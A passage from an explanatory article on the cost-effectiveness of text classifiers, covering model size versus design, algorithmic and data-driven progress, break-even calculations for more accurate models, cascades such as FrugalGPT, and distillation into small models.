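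Sutton's lesson is also about the direction of research over decades. Someone choosing a spam filter this year has to pay current prices, so a hand-built feature may be the right choice even if it will be obsolete in ten years.

### Bigger, more complex and better trained

The two sides often misunderstand each other because "complex" can mean two things. A model can be bigger, with more of the same parts, as BERT-large has twice as many blocks as BERT-base, or it can have a more complex design, with more kinds of parts. Text GCN is a modest-sized model with an elaborate design, while GPT-3 is a huge model with a plain one. Most of the evidence against small architectural changes therefore has little bearing on size, and the scaling laws are not evidence for complicated designs.

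A third kind of change makes a model better for the same computation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as reducing the computation needed to reach the same level of capability. The improvement may come from the architecture, training settings or data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) gives a well-known example. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher after training on more text using about the same amount of computation.

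In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared the contribution of better data with that of better models and training methods. They trained small models on combinations of published training recipes and text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the computation needed for a given score 12-fold, and better models and training methods cut it 3.7-fold. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, millions of times fewer than a leading model, and some gains from model design grow with scale. The result is still consistent with the gains that BERT and ULMFiT made from extra pre-training on a benchmark's own texts.

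Anthropic also says that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports. Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Sam McCandlish, his co-author on the 2020 work and a co-founder of Anthropic, says that many recent gains came from better algorithms and not only from more computation. But McCandlish still considers computation an important foundation of AI research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

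Part of Kaplan's evidence comes from three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all three had nearly the same loss after pre-training, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index that combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. The differences in score came mainly from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. The higher scores still took more computation, both for reinforcement learning and for the long chains of reasoning that o1 and o3 write before they answer.

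Finding better algorithms also takes computing power, because researchers have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45, so doubling research computing alone would speed up progress by 37%. This is one reason McCandlish can credit algorithms with many of the gains and still consider computation important.

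A gain that takes a lot of computation today may soon take much less, because algorithms are improving. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) cites an estimate by Epoch AI that the computation needed to reach a given loss falls about threefold a year. If that rate also held for classification, a gain that now requires 32 times the computation of a simpler model would, in a little over three years, require only as much as the simpler model uses today.

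### When a gain pays for itself

Suppose a better model costs an extra *c* per text and lowers the error rate by Δ. It avoids one error for every 1/Δ texts, so each avoided error costs *c*/Δ. The model is worth the extra cost only if avoiding an error is worth more than that.

If a better model costs $0.001 more per text and lowers the error rate by 0.5 percentage points, then over a million texts it costs $1,000 more and avoids 5,000 errors. It breaks even if each error costs $0.20. A shop sorting reviews on its website may not lose that much from a misplaced review. A company that sends customers' complaints to the right department probably loses more than that each time an employee has to forward one.

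| Gain in accuracy | Break-even value of an avoided error, at $0.001 extra per text |
|---|---|
| 0.1 points | $1.00 |
| 0.5 points | $0.20 |
| 2 points | $0.05 |
| 5 points | $0.02 |

Uncertainty about the gain makes the break-even value uncertain too. If a benchmark shows a gain of 0.5 points with a margin of error of 0.4, the true break-even value could be anywhere from $0.11 to $1.00. If the margin is as large as the gain, there may be no value at which the better model pays for itself. The break-even value also depends on the gain on the user's own texts, which may be easier or harder than the benchmark's.

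Some errors also cost more than others. On the bug reports that Kanatov and colleagues used, fine-tuned Llama 3 and CodeBERT were about equally accurate, but CodeBERT found more of the critical reports. A company that loses a lot from each missed critical bug should prefer CodeBERT, which is also far smaller. The rule still works if each kind of error is assigned its own cost.

Fixed costs matter when there are few texts. If preparing the better model costs F and the user will classify N texts, the break-even value becomes (*c* + F/N)/Δ. With a preparation cost of $1,000, the break-even value in the example above is $2.20 for 100,000 texts and $0.22 for ten million.

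Fixed costs often favour the large model, because it needs no training labels. Bowman and Dahl's estimate for a large benchmark implies at least 20 cents per label, so 10,000 labels cost $2,000 or more. An LLM at $0.001 per text would have to classify two million texts to cost $2,000. A researcher with a thousand abstracts would pay about a dollar to use the LLM, which is less than it would cost to train even the simplest classifier.

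On a phone, memory and speed may matter more than money. *Which Design Decisions in AI-enabled Mobile Applications Contribute to Greener AI?* (Creus Castanyer, Martínez-Fernández and Franch, 2021) tested image and text classifiers on mobile devices, with IMDb and Amazon reviews among the datasets. Storage grew in proportion to a model's parameters, but accuracy did not. The paper advises developers to start with a small model and enlarge it only if its accuracy is too low. Zschache and Hartwig give public agencies much the same advice.

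### Using the large model only where it helps

Many texts are easy enough for a cheap model to classify correctly, so a cascade runs the cheap model on every text and sends only the low-confidence ones to a large model. Suppose the cheap model is 98% accurate on the 80% of texts where it is most confident and 70.5% accurate on the rest, or 92.5% overall. If the large model is 98% accurate on the first group and 85% on the second, it would reach 95.4% on its own, and the cascade would match that with a fifth of the calls to the large model. If each of those calls costs $0.001, the large model costs about $0.007 per avoided error in the cascade, compared with $0.034 on its own.

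Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) tested cascades of commercial LLMs in *FrugalGPT*. A small trained model judged whether each answer was reliable, and unreliable answers sent the question to a more expensive LLM. The cascade matched the accuracy of the best single LLM at 98% lower cost on a task that classifies news headlines about the price of gold, and at 59% lower cost on a reading-comprehension task. The saving depends on prices, which have changed since 2023, and on how well the cheap model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, because an overconfident model classifies texts that it should have passed on.

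Distillation uses the large model only during training. The large model labels a collection of texts, and a small model learns to reproduce its answers. The small model often learns from the probabilities for every class, which contain more information than a single label. For example, they distinguish a review that the large model rates 55% positive from one it rates 99% positive. Sanh and colleagues used this method in 2019 to make DistilBERT, which was 40% smaller than BERT and 60% faster, and kept 97% of its performance on a set of language-understanding tasks. In *DocBERT* (2019), Adhikari and colleagues distilled BERT-large into small LSTMs, which matched BERT-base on several document-classification datasets with a thirtieth of the parameters.

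With an LLM as the teacher, 10,000 labels at $0.001 each would cost $10, and the small model could then classify any number of texts for almost nothing. The small model also learns the teacher's mistakes. Random mistakes do little harm, but mistakes that follow a pattern can lower accuracy by several points, as Khan and Misri found in their experiments. A few hundred human labels, which might cost $100, are enough to detect a drop of that size.
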